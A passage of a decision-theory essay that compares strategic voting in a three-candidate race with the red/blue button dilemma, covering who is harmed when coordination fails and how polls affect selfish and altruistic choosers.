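A failed attempt also harms different people in the two cases. If A's supporters hold out and C wins, B's 30 supporters suffer as well, though they had no part in the attempt. When blue falls short, only those who pressed it die, so a woman who presses blue risks only her own life unless she has persuaded others to join her. Someone who votes for a hopeless favorite risks a result that 60 people care about, and the other 59 have reason to complain.

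For the same reason, polls are useful to selfish voters but not to selfish button pressers. If B and C are tied, an A supporter raises her own expected payoff from 3 to 6 by voting for B. When a selfish button presser is pivotal, she lives whichever button she presses, so no poll can give her a positive reason to press blue.

A poll before the button vote could still sway people who care about others, in either direction, because how much they must care for blue to be worth pressing depends heavily on the share of blue votes they expect. They would also need to allow for false answers, since someone who plans to press red but hopes strangers will press blue has good reason to tell the pollster "blue".
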